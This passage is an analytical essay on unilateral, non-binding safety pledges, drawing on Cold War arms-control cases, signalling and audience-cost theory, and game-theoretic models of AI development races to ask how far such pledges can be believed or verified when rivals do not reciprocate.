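# Unilateral, Non-Binding Safety Pledges and How Far They Can Be Verified When No Rival Reciprocates

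## Unilateral pledges, their audiences and the dispute about their worth

A unilateral pledge is a public promise of restraint that one state or company makes without an agreement with any rival. Governments have made such promises about nuclear tests, biological weapons and weapons in space, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them about the systems they build. Most are non-binding, meaning the maker does not intend to create a legal obligation. The counterpart is the rival whose matching restraint or inspection would make the pledge mutual. It reciprocates when it takes a matching step, whether or not the two sides negotiated it. People disagree most sharply about these pledges when the counterpart neither reciprocates nor inspects.

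In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told nine visiting American senators, all Democrats, that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into outer space. The official text, a United Nations document, applied the commitment only while other countries, including the United States, also held back. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed*, Western military experts thought he had timed the announcement to a coming test of an American anti-satellite missile. No agreement entitled either government to inspect the other's anti-satellite weapons, and bilateral talks about them had ended in 1979.

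Washington declined to follow the Soviet ban. In September 1985 Moscow warned that it would consider itself free to deploy if the American test went ahead. The Reagan administration replied that the warning had "little practical meaning" because the Soviet Union had had a working system for years (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Within two weeks the United States had fired its missile at a target in space, and a cosmonaut in orbit was protesting on Soviet television (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985). Even so, the ban still stood in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own*, and Moscow was again threatening to drop it over an American test.

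### What counts as a unilateral pledge

Andropov's promise was a moratorium, a declared and reversible halt to an activity such as testing or deployment. It was also a conditional pledge, one that applies or lapses depending on what rivals do. Both are types of "unilateral measures". *Disarmament and Limitation of Armaments* (Sur, 1992), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines these as the positions, statements and conduct that states adopt on their own and can apply without negotiations or reciprocal gestures.

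A treaty contains promises from both sides, so if one party breaks it, the other has recognised grounds for complaint and countermeasures. A unilateral pledge gives its maker no right to demand anything of a rival. A state can sometimes bind itself in law by declaration alone, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 in a case about French nuclear tests, but even then only the declaring state is bound.

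Parallel unilateral steps are closer to a treaty, because two rivals restrain themselves over the same period, though each does so by its own declaration. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic nuclear arms. It never entered into force, but both observed its limits for about ten years. Blix, in *Can arms control survive this dangerous age of war and rearmament*, recommends "parallel unilateral pledges" as a more modest aim than a full treaty, and cites the 1991 American and Soviet cuts in tactical nuclear weapons. Both precedents are weak evidence of what a pledge achieves when the rival does not reciprocate, because in each case the rival also acted.

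A negotiating offer takes effect only if the other side accepts it, whereas a pledge takes effect when its maker announces it or on a date the maker sets. Conditional pledges fall between the two, and Sur describes them as a kind of "public negotiation at one remove". On 31 March 1958, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests but reserved the right to resume if Britain and the United States carried on. Both did, and the Soviet Union declared that it would match their explosions one for one. By early November all three had stopped, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In the United Nations' *Unilateral nuclear disarmament measures* (1984), four government experts recount this sequence and offer a useful test for a unilateral step, which is that it may lead to negotiations but does not originate in them.

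The UNIDIR study *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) classifies unilateral initiatives as declaratory or operational, temporary or enduring, and promissory or renunciatory. A declaratory measure has no immediate effect beyond the words. The standard example is a no-first-use pledge, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, which leaves every warhead in place. An operational measure changes conduct, as when a government stops testing or destroys stocks. Temporary and enduring measures differ in how long the maker says the restraint will last, which is not always how long it actually lasts. A promissory measure commits its maker to do something, and a renunciatory one commits it to refrain from something. Sur found that renunciations are much more common in disarmament.

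In these terms, Andropov's pledge was renunciatory and temporary. It is harder to say whether it was operational, because that depends on whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have launched anything. The same doubt applies to a company that promises not to release a product it may never have meant to release. AI developers usually make their promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks are partly promissory (the developer will add protections) and partly renunciatory (it will not proceed without them). A developer can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2026.

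Bidgood and Revill list speed as the first advantage of a unilateral pledge, since a government can act without a long negotiation. It can also keep the measure flexible. Rivals with dissimilar arsenals can each choose a restraint that fits their own forces, without having to find a common formula. However, there is no guarantee that a rival will reciprocate, there is usually no agreed monitoring, and the flexibility that makes a pledge easy to adopt also allows a sudden, destabilising reversal. Bidgood and Revill studied three American and Soviet cases, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise.

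### Four audiences for one sentence

A pledger usually addresses allies and the public at home and abroad as well as its counterpart, and each audience has different things to gain or lose.

A rival's officials ask what the pledger can still do. Sur observed that people who reason from military capabilities pay more attention to what a unilateral measure leaves out than to what it contains. The United States responded to Andropov in this way, pointing out that his promise covered future launches but left an existing weapon in place.

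A pledge of restraint that reassures a state's adversary can alarm the allies that rely on that state for protection. Tong Zhao, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, mentions regional concerns that an American no-first-use pledge might embolden China to use conventional force against U.S. allies.

At home, a pledge can relieve political pressure, justify a cut in military spending or add to a leader's legacy. It can also be aimed at politics in the rival country. Andropov made his promise to opposition senators, and the House of Representatives later voted to prohibit American anti-satellite tests. In *Violating SALT*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Hackett objected that most members had voted without knowing of Soviet electronic interference with American satellites, and that a test ban would lock the United States into an inferior position. That the vote followed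 the Soviet promise does not show that the promise changed any votes, but it does explain why opponents took an unverified statement seriously enough to fight it.

The world public learns of pledges mostly through the United Nations and the press. The Soviet Union pledged no first use of nuclear weapons at a special session of the General Assembly in 1982, and added that the peoples of the world had a right to expect the other nuclear powers to follow. A speech like this exposes rivals to criticism if they refuse. Some proposals go further and include what historians of disarmament call a joker, a clause meant to make the other side reject an otherwise attractive proposal.

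The same pledge can therefore reassure one listener and look like a trick to another, and both can be reasonable. *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, in the American opinion magazine *Reason*, treated the 1983 promise as a move in a Soviet "peace" strategy (the quotation marks are the article's). That same autumn Pike (1983), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, urged Washington to accept a Soviet proposal for a moratorium on anti-satellite tests before a new American weapon made a ban harder to verify. Podvig (2013) finds that diplomacy and propaganda were the most visible part of the Soviet response to American missile-defence plans in this period, but also that the Soviet leadership really did fear American military activity in space. Seeking publicity is thus poor evidence that a government was insincere.

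It may still be good evidence that the rival will not believe the pledge. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to raise a planned pledge privately with the other side before announcing it, so that officials there are less likely to dismiss it as a stunt. Their main cautionary example is Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 nuclear test moratorium, which Washington learned of only a day before the public did.

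### Who checks, when the counterpart does not

Verification means monitoring what a party does and judging whether that conduct keeps the promise. In arms control, the other party normally does both. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START agreement on strategic arms, each side sent inspectors to the other. Each also used its national technical means, the satellites, seismic stations and other sensors with which a state monitors others without their help. The other party has reason to look hard because it would suffer most from cheating, and it gets access by granting the same in return.

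A unilateral pledge has no such exchange behind it. A rival that has promised nothing cannot insist on entry, and a pledger has little reason to open its sites to a rival whose own sites stay shut. How well the rival can verify the pledge without entry depends heavily on the activity. Foreign sensors can detect large explosions and rocket launches, but they cannot detect an intention not to use a weapon first, which remains untested until a war. A weapon's size also matters. Pike warned that the new American anti-satellite weapon was so small that verifying limits on it might prove "insurmountable".

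Bidgood and Revill also point to demonstrative verification, in which the pledger itself proves compliance to an international audience without a treaty, for example by inviting foreign visitors or publishing records of destruction. This answers the charge that unilateral pledges are by nature impossible to check, which Jayantha Dhanapala, then UNIDIR's director, came close to making in his preface to Sur's volume. The pledger still chooses what to show, however, so the asymmetry between it and its audience remains.

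### Four views of what pledges are worth

Sceptics regard most unilateral pledges as cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice, so insincere actors can make them as easily as sincere ones. They would believe a costly signal, an act or statement that requires more sacrifice than an insincere actor would accept. They also think that unverified promises can do harm by making trusting governments less vigilant. Sur, who does not oppose unilateral measures, recalls states whose neighbours took their disarmament as an invitation to aggression.

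Others value pledges as a way to get a rival to reciprocate when neither side trusts the other enough to negotiate. The best-known version of this idea is the psychologist Charles Osgood's GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), a strategy of small, announced unilateral steps meant to draw matching steps from a rival. The steps must never impair the pledger's ability to defend itself. They continue for a considerable time even without a response, and they become riskier only as the rival responds.

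Another defence of unilateral pledges is that the pledger's own public can help enforce them. A leader who breaks a public promise may suffer politically at home, which is known as an audience cost. The prospect of this can keep the leader to the promise even if the rival never believed it.

The least demanding view is that a pledge is worth making whenever the restraint is in the pledger's own interest. Giving up a weapon that is useless, expensive or dangerous to its owner makes sense whatever others do, and any improvement in relations is a bonus. Sur suggests that much arms limitation comes about this way, through separate national decisions that happen to converge.

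These positions are compatible, and scholars have long studied them together. Ramberg, Druckman and colleagues group their essays on arms control without negotiation under inducing reciprocation, defence practice and domestic politics, which roughly correspond to the three favourable views. But the views conflict in one respect. A painful restraint is better evidence of the pledger's intentions than one that suits the pledger, but a government will be more tempted to drop it if nobody reciprocates. The argument from audience costs also assumes that the public can discover a breach and punish it, which fits an elected government far better than the Soviet leadership of 1983.

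The evidence on GRIT is hard to interpret, as its supporters' favourite example shows. On 10 June 1963 the United States announced that it would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a treaty banning such tests followed the same year. The United Nations experts judged that the announcement met several of the GRIT rules, including that it asked for no prior promise in return. They also recorded widespread anxiety about radioactive fallout and a shared fear that nuclear weapons would spread, either of which might have produced a treaty without the announcement. Their mandate was to find ways of encouraging unilateral measures, so their favourable judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

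Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the dispute. Formal models can show when a statement that requires no sacrifice should change a rational rival's beliefs, provided the assumed incentives are right. Declassified archives are more useful for judging whether rivals reciprocate, because they record what officials said privately when a pledge arrived, though not what they would have done without it. The most direct evidence on audience costs comes from survey experiments, which ask people how they would judge a leader who broke a promise but don't observe how they vote. The technical record of monitoring shows which breaches an outsider could detect. Court rulings and the conduct of AI developers bear on whether anyone can hold a pledger to its word once keeping it becomes burdensome.

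## What theory predicts: when a pledge is believed and what it does to a race

Game theory treats a pledge as a message from an actor whose intentions the listener cannot observe. A government or company that intends to hold back will usually want to say so, but one that does not may make the same pledge because it benefits from being trusted. How much the pledge should change a rival's mind depends on how likely each kind of actor is to make it.

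### How far a pledge should shift belief

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the pledger is sincere, and that sincere actors make this sort of pledge 90% of the time. If insincere actors make it 80% of the time, then in 1,000 such situations the rival would expect 270 sincere pledges (90% of 300) and 560 insincere ones (80% of 700). Hearing a pledge should then raise the rival's belief that the pledger is sincere from 30% to only about 33% (270 of 830). If insincere actors make the pledge only 10% of the time, the rival would expect 70 insincere pledges, and hearing a pledge should raise that belief to about 79% (270 of 340).

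Bayes' rule gives the general form:

belief after the pledge = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability, in the rival's view before the pledge, that the pledger is sincere, a is how often sincere actors pledge, and b is how often insincere ones do. If p is 30% and a is 90%, the rival should think the pledger is more likely to be sincere than insincere only if b is below about 39%. The sincere pledger behaves the same way in both examples and may use the same words, but its credibility depends on how often insincere actors would make the same pledge, which it does not control.

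Silence is also informative. When 80% of insincere actors pledge, a silent actor has about an 18% chance of being sincere. When only 10% of them pledge, the figure is about 5%. An insincere actor therefore gains most by pledging when few other insincere actors do. Unless something deters them, more will pledge, and belief that a pledger is sincere will fall back from 79% towards 33%.

This is why theorists expect little from cheap talk between adversaries. In the standard model, published by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, cheap talk conveys less the further apart the interests of speaker and listener are, and eventually conveys nothing. But *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) describes later models in which a message about several issues can inform a listener even though a message about any one of them could not. A speaker that ranks issues cannot exaggerate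 the importance of one without playing down another, so a state that offers restraint in space but refuses it at sea may reveal something about its priorities. A promise about a single weapon does not involve this trade-off.

### Making a promise expensive to fake

A costly signal works by keeping b low. The cost has to fall on a dishonest actor that sends the signal, but it need not fall on honest pledgers, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes a similar test for AI developers, "fakeability", which is how hard it is to send a signal without taking the action that goes with it.

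One way to create such a cost dates from the 1950s, when the United States needed adversaries to believe its promise to defend distant allies. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a state can solve this problem by tying its own hands, which makes it harder to back out. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon gave this idea a domestic mechanism, the audience cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, then compared tying hands with sinking costs. A leader who sinks costs, for example by mobilising troops, incurs them at the outset whatever happens afterwards, while a leader who ties hands incurs them only by failing to follow through.

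In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and he found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made it damaging to back down may have to fight. For a pledge of restraint, one advantage of tying hands is that a public promise carries no penalty for a pledger who keeps it. The danger of being locked in is different, because a leader who has publicly renounced a weapon may find it hard to respond if a rival surges ahead with one.

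Real signals often combine the two mechanisms. Mobilisation, for example, costs money but also makes fighting more attractive. In his work on military coercion, Slantchev argues that theories must account for both effects. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two types by asking when the cost arises and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. The table applies his scheme to restraint.

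| When the cost arises | Cost is the same whatever the pledger does | Cost depends on whether the pledger complies |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the pledge | Sunk cost: scrapping a production line | Reducible cost: a deposit that the pledger recovers by complying |
| Later | Installment cost: paying for foreign observers every year | Tied hands: a public promise that audiences will punish the pledger for breaking |

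Installment costs can be large. Quek estimates that the United States spends about $260 million a year to maintain a nuclear base with 20 warheads in a NATO country, excluding construction. But a government can stop paying, so a promise of future payments may need something else to back it up. A sunk cost avoids this problem because it has already been paid, but it gives the pledger no reason to keep its word later.

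CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, applied the same four types to AI in 2023. It lists unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test AI models as examples of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. But a policy statement is cheap talk if nobody would notice a breach.

### When it pays to keep the promise

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a public promise would reassure adversaries only if the audience cost of breaking it (A) were at least as large as what even a highly aggressive government would expect to gain by cheating (G).

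Audiences can punish only the breaches they discover, so a calculating pledger will discount A by the chance of detection, d. The condition for keeping the pledge then becomes:

d × A ≥ G

If cheating is worth 20 units and exposure would carry an audience cost of 100, the pledger has reason to comply as long as the chance of detection is at least 20%. At a 10% chance of detection, the audience cost has to be ten times the gain from cheating, and at 1%, a hundred times. As the chance of detection approaches zero, so does the expected penalty, and no finite audience cost can deter a pledger with something to gain. Then the promise is kept only by pledgers whose gain from cheating is zero or negative, because they would rather hold back anyway.

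Audience-cost theory could largely omit d in its original setting, because everyone can see when a president threatens to fight and then backs down. A laboratory that continues work its government has renounced, however, may stay hidden for years. A pledger can raise d by opening itself to observers, but only as far as its security allows.

Poor detection also encourages insincere pledges. An actor that plans to cheat gains G whether or not it pledges. Pledging adds the benefit of being believed in the meantime, but also an expected punishment of d × A. The actor will therefore pledge whenever the benefit exceeds the expected punishment. This is nearly always the case when d is close to zero, so b rises and rivals should discount everyone's pledges, including the honest ones.

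But when d × A exceeds G, even an insincere pledger will comply, so the rival can rely on the pledger's conduct without trusting its motives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon separated them. An unmatched pledge may achieve only one of the two. For example, a pledger that destroys an expensive stockpile may convince a rival of its present intentions but remain free to rebuild.

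A may also be small, even for elected leaders. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the country. If voters welcomed the breach, the audience cost could even become a reward. (Survey experiments have tested how voters react to broken promises.) Other states can punish a breach in their later dealings with the pledger, but only if the breach leaves them able to.

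G can grow after the pledge. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A promise that is easy to keep while a technology is immature may become very expensive to keep once the technology works, and sums that look like a serious penalty today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. They also describe a type-shift problem, which is that the people in charge may change, or change their minds. In the earlier example a rival ended up 79% confident that the pledger was sincere. If there is a 20% chance that a sincere government will give way to an insincere one before the pledge matters, that confidence falls to about 64%. (This ignores the possibility of a change in the other direction.)

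A pledger could respond by reducing G instead of raising A. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its lead. Their most ambitious proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist.

A pledge can still be useful without producing certainty. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive lead is technically possible, a 50% chance that the United States is on course to obtain one if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would use that lead aggressively. The overall threat is then 12.5%. A pledge that halves the chance of aggressive use lowers the threat to about 6%. A rival that would consider a preventive attack only above 10% would no longer consider one, even though it still sees a one-in-four chance that the United States would exploit a lead if it had one.

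### Reassurance and why it is harder than a threat

Fearon's mechanisms come from crises in which states want to look determined, whereas a pledge of restraint is meant to make the state that issues it look harmless. Andrew Kydd models this kind of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), where states cannot see each other's preferences. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, and an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse. Two trustworthy states may still arm against each other out of fear, a situation known as the security dilemma. Kydd finds that they can escape it through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

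A numerical example shows why this condition matters. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 units to a trustworthy state and 2 to an untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy state would make a unilateral arms cut with an expected loss of 3, so the cut would distinguish the two. If the values are reversed because the untrustworthy state plans to exploit the trust it gains, deterring it from making the cut would take an expected loss of more than 5. The trustworthy state would accept no more than 2, so no gesture of any size could prove good faith. Patell and Guest worry about this with powerful AI, since an aggressive state might accept almost any sacrifice while it waited for a decisive lead.

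The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* support the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts. Yoder objects to the assumptions of the broader reassurance literature, which he thinks make credible gestures look too easy. A rising state may cooperate now only because others are strong enough to constrain it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Threats do not have this problem, because a rising state becomes more willing to fight as it grows stronger, which makes its present threats more believable.

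Many reassuring gestures also leave an honest state more vulnerable. If fear kept 70% of sincere states from pledging, and insincere ones still pledged 10% of the time, a pledge would raise the rival's belief from 30% to only 56%, compared with 79% when nearly all sincere states pledged. The high risk that was supposed to make the pledge convincing would then be part of the reason it failed to convince. It is also hard to tell how broadly a gesture reflects a state's intentions. A state with hostile aims has an incentive to make concessions on issues its rival hardly cares about and present them as proof of good intentions in general.

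Yoder adds that a state has no incentive to reassure unless the other side could impose costs on it. This limits what a rival can infer from a pledge, because fear of a hostile reaction gives both sincere and insincere states a reason to make one.

### Osgood's steps and the rival who pockets them

GRIT is an attempt to get round mutual fear by dividing reassurance into steps that are too small to be dangerous. Osgood called it "an arms race in reverse". An article in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of the rules from his 1962 book. Two of them tell the initiator to raise its risks only as the rival responds, and to persist through silence or new tension elsewhere. The other four are as follows:

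- The initiator varies the steps by field and place, so that they include scientific, economic and legal measures as well as disarmament.
- It prevents the opponent from predicting the field, place and timing of a step before the announcement.
- It must sincerely intend to reduce tension.
- It announces each step publicly before carrying it out, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the opponent to reciprocate in some form.

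The rule about announcements lets observers compare what the initiator said it would do with what it does. Each time the two match, the initiator adds to a record that no single speech could provide. A state that only wanted publicity would have to keep doing what it announced to maintain that record.

The standard objection is that a rival can accept the benefit of each step and simply wait for the next. GRIT limits the damage by raising the risks gradually. But an insincere state could also take a step small enough to be safe, so such a step proves little about sincerity. A patient rival can also return small favours until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Bidgood, who has proposed GRIT as a way to restart nuclear engagement between the United States and Russia, cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler's point that GRIT has no mechanism of its own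 to ensure that a rival that proved trustworthy on small matters will remain so as the temptation grows. She also notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded his rules to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator.

The advice to persist is harder to follow when the rival stays silent. Suppose the initiator first thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is willing to cooperate. If a willing rival ignores any given step 40% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time, three unanswered steps should reduce that chance to about 8%, and persisting looks futile. If willing rivals are slower and ignore 70% of steps, the chance is still about 32%, and persisting makes sense. The six rules don't show how to tell which case applies, so the initiator has to guess.

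### The cost of falling behind

A pledge may also slow its maker down. In a race this can help a rival that has promised nothing, so even a sincere and credible pledge might leave everyone less safe.

Consider two developers racing to build a dangerous technology, where only the winner's product can cause a disaster. Without a pledge, the first developer's product would carry a 10% risk and its rival's a 20% risk, and the rival has a 30% chance of winning. The total risk is 70% of 10% plus 30% of 20%, which comes to 13%. Now the first developer makes a safety pledge that cuts its own risk to 5% but improves the rival's chance of winning to q. The total risk becomes:

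5% × (1 − q) + 20% × q

If the rival's chance of winning, q, stays at 30%, total risk falls to 9.5%. Total risk stays under the original 13% as long as q is below about 53%, and rises to 14% if q reaches 60%. The pledge can therefore reduce total risk even if its maker loses much of its lead.

The 53% threshold depends on how the rival reacts. If the rival becomes more careless and its risk rises from 20% to 25%, the threshold falls to 40%. If it takes more care because it faces less pressure, and its risk falls to 15%, the threshold rises to 80%. The first developer may also dislike losing, apart from any risk of disaster. If it regards a successful rival product as a fifth as bad as a disaster, it should pledge only if q stays below about 41%.

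The example also assumes that the rival was more dangerous to begin with. If both started with a 10% risk and the rival did not change its behaviour, the pledge could not raise total risk, whoever won. The argument that restraint lets a worse rival win therefore holds only if the pledger is right that its rival is worse, and the pledger has an obvious bias on that question.

### How rivals respond in models of AI races

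The worked example leaves open how the rival reacts, which race models try to derive. In the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. When μ is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners.

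Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. They also solve the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all teams' capabilities. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.5.

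| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their competitors', since teams that know they are weak, or that a competitor is close behind, have a stronger reason to cut corners. Making a pledge verifiable may therefore add risk, because a developer that publishes test results to prove its restraint may also show its competitors how advanced it is.

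The model doesn't include pledges, since the teams choose their safety levels at the same time and none can commit to one beforehand. But its payoffs imply what would happen if the leader did commit. When all capabilities are public, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity. Above that level, the runner-up does better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, that maximum is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

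Suppose this leader pledges a safety level of 0.7 and sticks to it. The runner-up can now win by going just below 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to about 60%. If the leader pledges 0.9 instead, the runner-up can win at just below 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. A modest unmatched pledge therefore makes this race more dangerous, while an ambitious one makes it safer because the runner-up can win while taking less risk. The leader would want to abandon either pledge, since its expected payoff drops from 0.5 to about 0.16 with the first and 0.24 with the second.

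These results depend heavily on the assumptions that caution always reduces speed and that whoever finishes first takes everything. If customers paid more for a safer product, or a late finisher could still win a share of the market, the leader would lose less by pledging and the runner-up would gain less by overtaking it.

Armstrong's teams also choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and at the highest level the technology is safe. Before then, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build or, once it has reached the second level, a weaker version that it understands better. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if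 it wins the race and −e if it loses, where e is again called enmity. Since e is less than 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

The state that is behind takes the greater risks only under some conditions. If enmity is moderate, or its technology is too crude to have much chance of working, it waits, and the danger grows only if it catches up. If enmity is high and even the crude technology has a reasonable chance of working, it gambles on that technology. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A leader's pledge to pause would make catching up more likely, so it could calm a race against a desperate and capable rival, but it could also start a race against a rival that had more or less given up.

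The leader's willingness to wait depends partly on what it expects to happen if its rival catches up. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the leader holds off because it expects both states to deploy only the weaker version once the rival catches up. An agreement could provide that assurance, but when the rival has promised nothing, the leader has to infer what the rival will do from its incentives.

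Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can backfire through what they call risk compensation. In an example with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage of the race. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Safety research that a pledger shares with its rival could have this effect if it made the technology only somewhat safer. Enmity is the only factor they study whose effect always runs in the same direction, and more of it never reduces the risk. A pledge that made the rival less afraid of losing could therefore help even if it slowed nobody down, but only if the rival believed it.

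Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so their figures are best cases. Real rivals might fail to coordinate on that equilibrium.

### Promises inside a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to an evolutionary race model, in which developers tend to copy successful strategies rather than calculate an optimal one. Developers race in pairs for a large prize. Safe development costs money and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development is free and faster, but has some probability of ending in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

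When unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for everyone if the probability of disaster is above about 33%. But developers that copy more successful rivals do not settle on safety by themselves until the probability exceeds about 78%, so they face a dilemma between those two figures. For example, with a 50% probability of disaster and Han and colleagues' other parameters, two safe developers earn 51 units each per round, while two unsafe ones expect 38.5 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and the unsafe one expects about 76.

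Developers in this model can commit to safety before the race starts, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can impose a penalty that slows the violator down. Nobody punishes a developer that declined to commit. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to commit, develop safely with partners that also commit, develop unsafely with everyone else, and punish those that break the commitment. Where the probability of disaster is below 33%, unsafe developers that make no promises come to dominate, and in the model this is the best outcome for society.

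However, the voluntary commitments in the title are bilateral and enforceable rather than unilateral, and developers using the successful strategy drop their restraint as soon as the other side refuses to join. The strategy closest to unmatched restraint is to make no commitment but always develop safely, and it becomes the most common only when the probability of disaster is high. The model also assumes that a developer can see when its partner has cheated. When punishing a cheat reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, some developers that commit and then cheat survive in the population. *The IAEA Solution*, another model by Stafford and Trager, also relies on a two-sided pact, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

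The 0.6 units that a lone safe developer earns depend on the assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but neither harms the safe developer nor gives it another chance at the prize. If the safe developer could instead collect the whole prize whenever its unsafe competitor had a disaster, then at a 50% probability of disaster it would expect about 51 units per round, compared with 38.5 if it were also unsafe. Restraint would then be the better response to a competitor that refused to match it.

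## Disarmament proposals made for public opinion, 1927 to 1982

Between the 1920s and the 1980s, governments made many disarmament proposals largely for the wider public, and sometimes they expected or even wanted the rival to refuse. In models of signalling, by contrast, a promise is usually addressed to the rival. Most of the proposals were offers to negotiate rather than unilateral pledges. But two well-known pledges, the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1958 and the Soviet no-first-use promise of 1982, were part of the same diplomacy and met the same suspicion.

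### Litvinov at Geneva

On 30 November 1927 Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet deputy commissar for foreign affairs, proposed that every country abolish its army, navy and air force. He was speaking in Geneva to a League of Nations commission preparing a disarmament conference, at the first session the Soviet Union attended. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a collection from a Soviet state publisher, reprints the speech. Litvinov listed fourteen measures, among them scrapping all warships and closing war ministries, and wanted states to finish destroying their military stores within a year. If the capitalist states would not go so fast, he would accept four years. The draft convention he submitted in February 1928 would have disbanded half of all forces in the first year and outlawed works of military history.

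Litvinov gave several signs that he did not expect agreement. He began by saying that there was no reason to expect the causes of war to disappear under capitalism, and in 1921 his government had told the great powers that disarmament would result from the spread of Russia's social transformation. Litvinov also ignored France's well-known demand that a security arrangement come before any disarmament. According to the historian Hugh Phillips, Litvinov stressed that Moscow had little hope of positive results, but that simply by attending it could avoid being accused of blocking disarmament. Litvinov predicted that some would call his plan propaganda, and replied that he was making propaganda for peace and would continue to do so.

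The other delegates saw the danger of rejecting such a popular idea outright. The Czechoslovak delegate, Edvard Beneš, replied that the plan was "not even new", as the cable report *Soviet Proposals* put it, because Norway had proposed abolishing all armaments in 1922. The commission postponed the discussion until the following year. When it resumed, a French delegate observed that only one of ten speakers, the German, had supported the Soviet plan. Germany had already been disarmed by the Treaty of Versailles and had much to gain if others followed.

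Litvinov then proposed a more modest plan, in which states would cut their forces by a half, a third or a quarter depending on their size, but the commission rejected that too. The American magazine Time later wrote that critics had called him a hypocrite both times, and that nobody believed the Soviet Union would keep a pledge to disarm. The second plan suggests that Moscow wanted more than a refusal, since a partial cut was harder to dismiss as utopian. Potyarkin and Kortunov's volume maintains that Soviet disarmament policy was never mere rhetoric, but it also says these failed efforts won the Soviet Union sympathy around the world.

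### The joker

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee found "jokers" in both American and Soviet plans. A joker was a clause the rival could not accept. The rival therefore had to reject the whole package, and the proposer could then accuse it of opposing disarmament.

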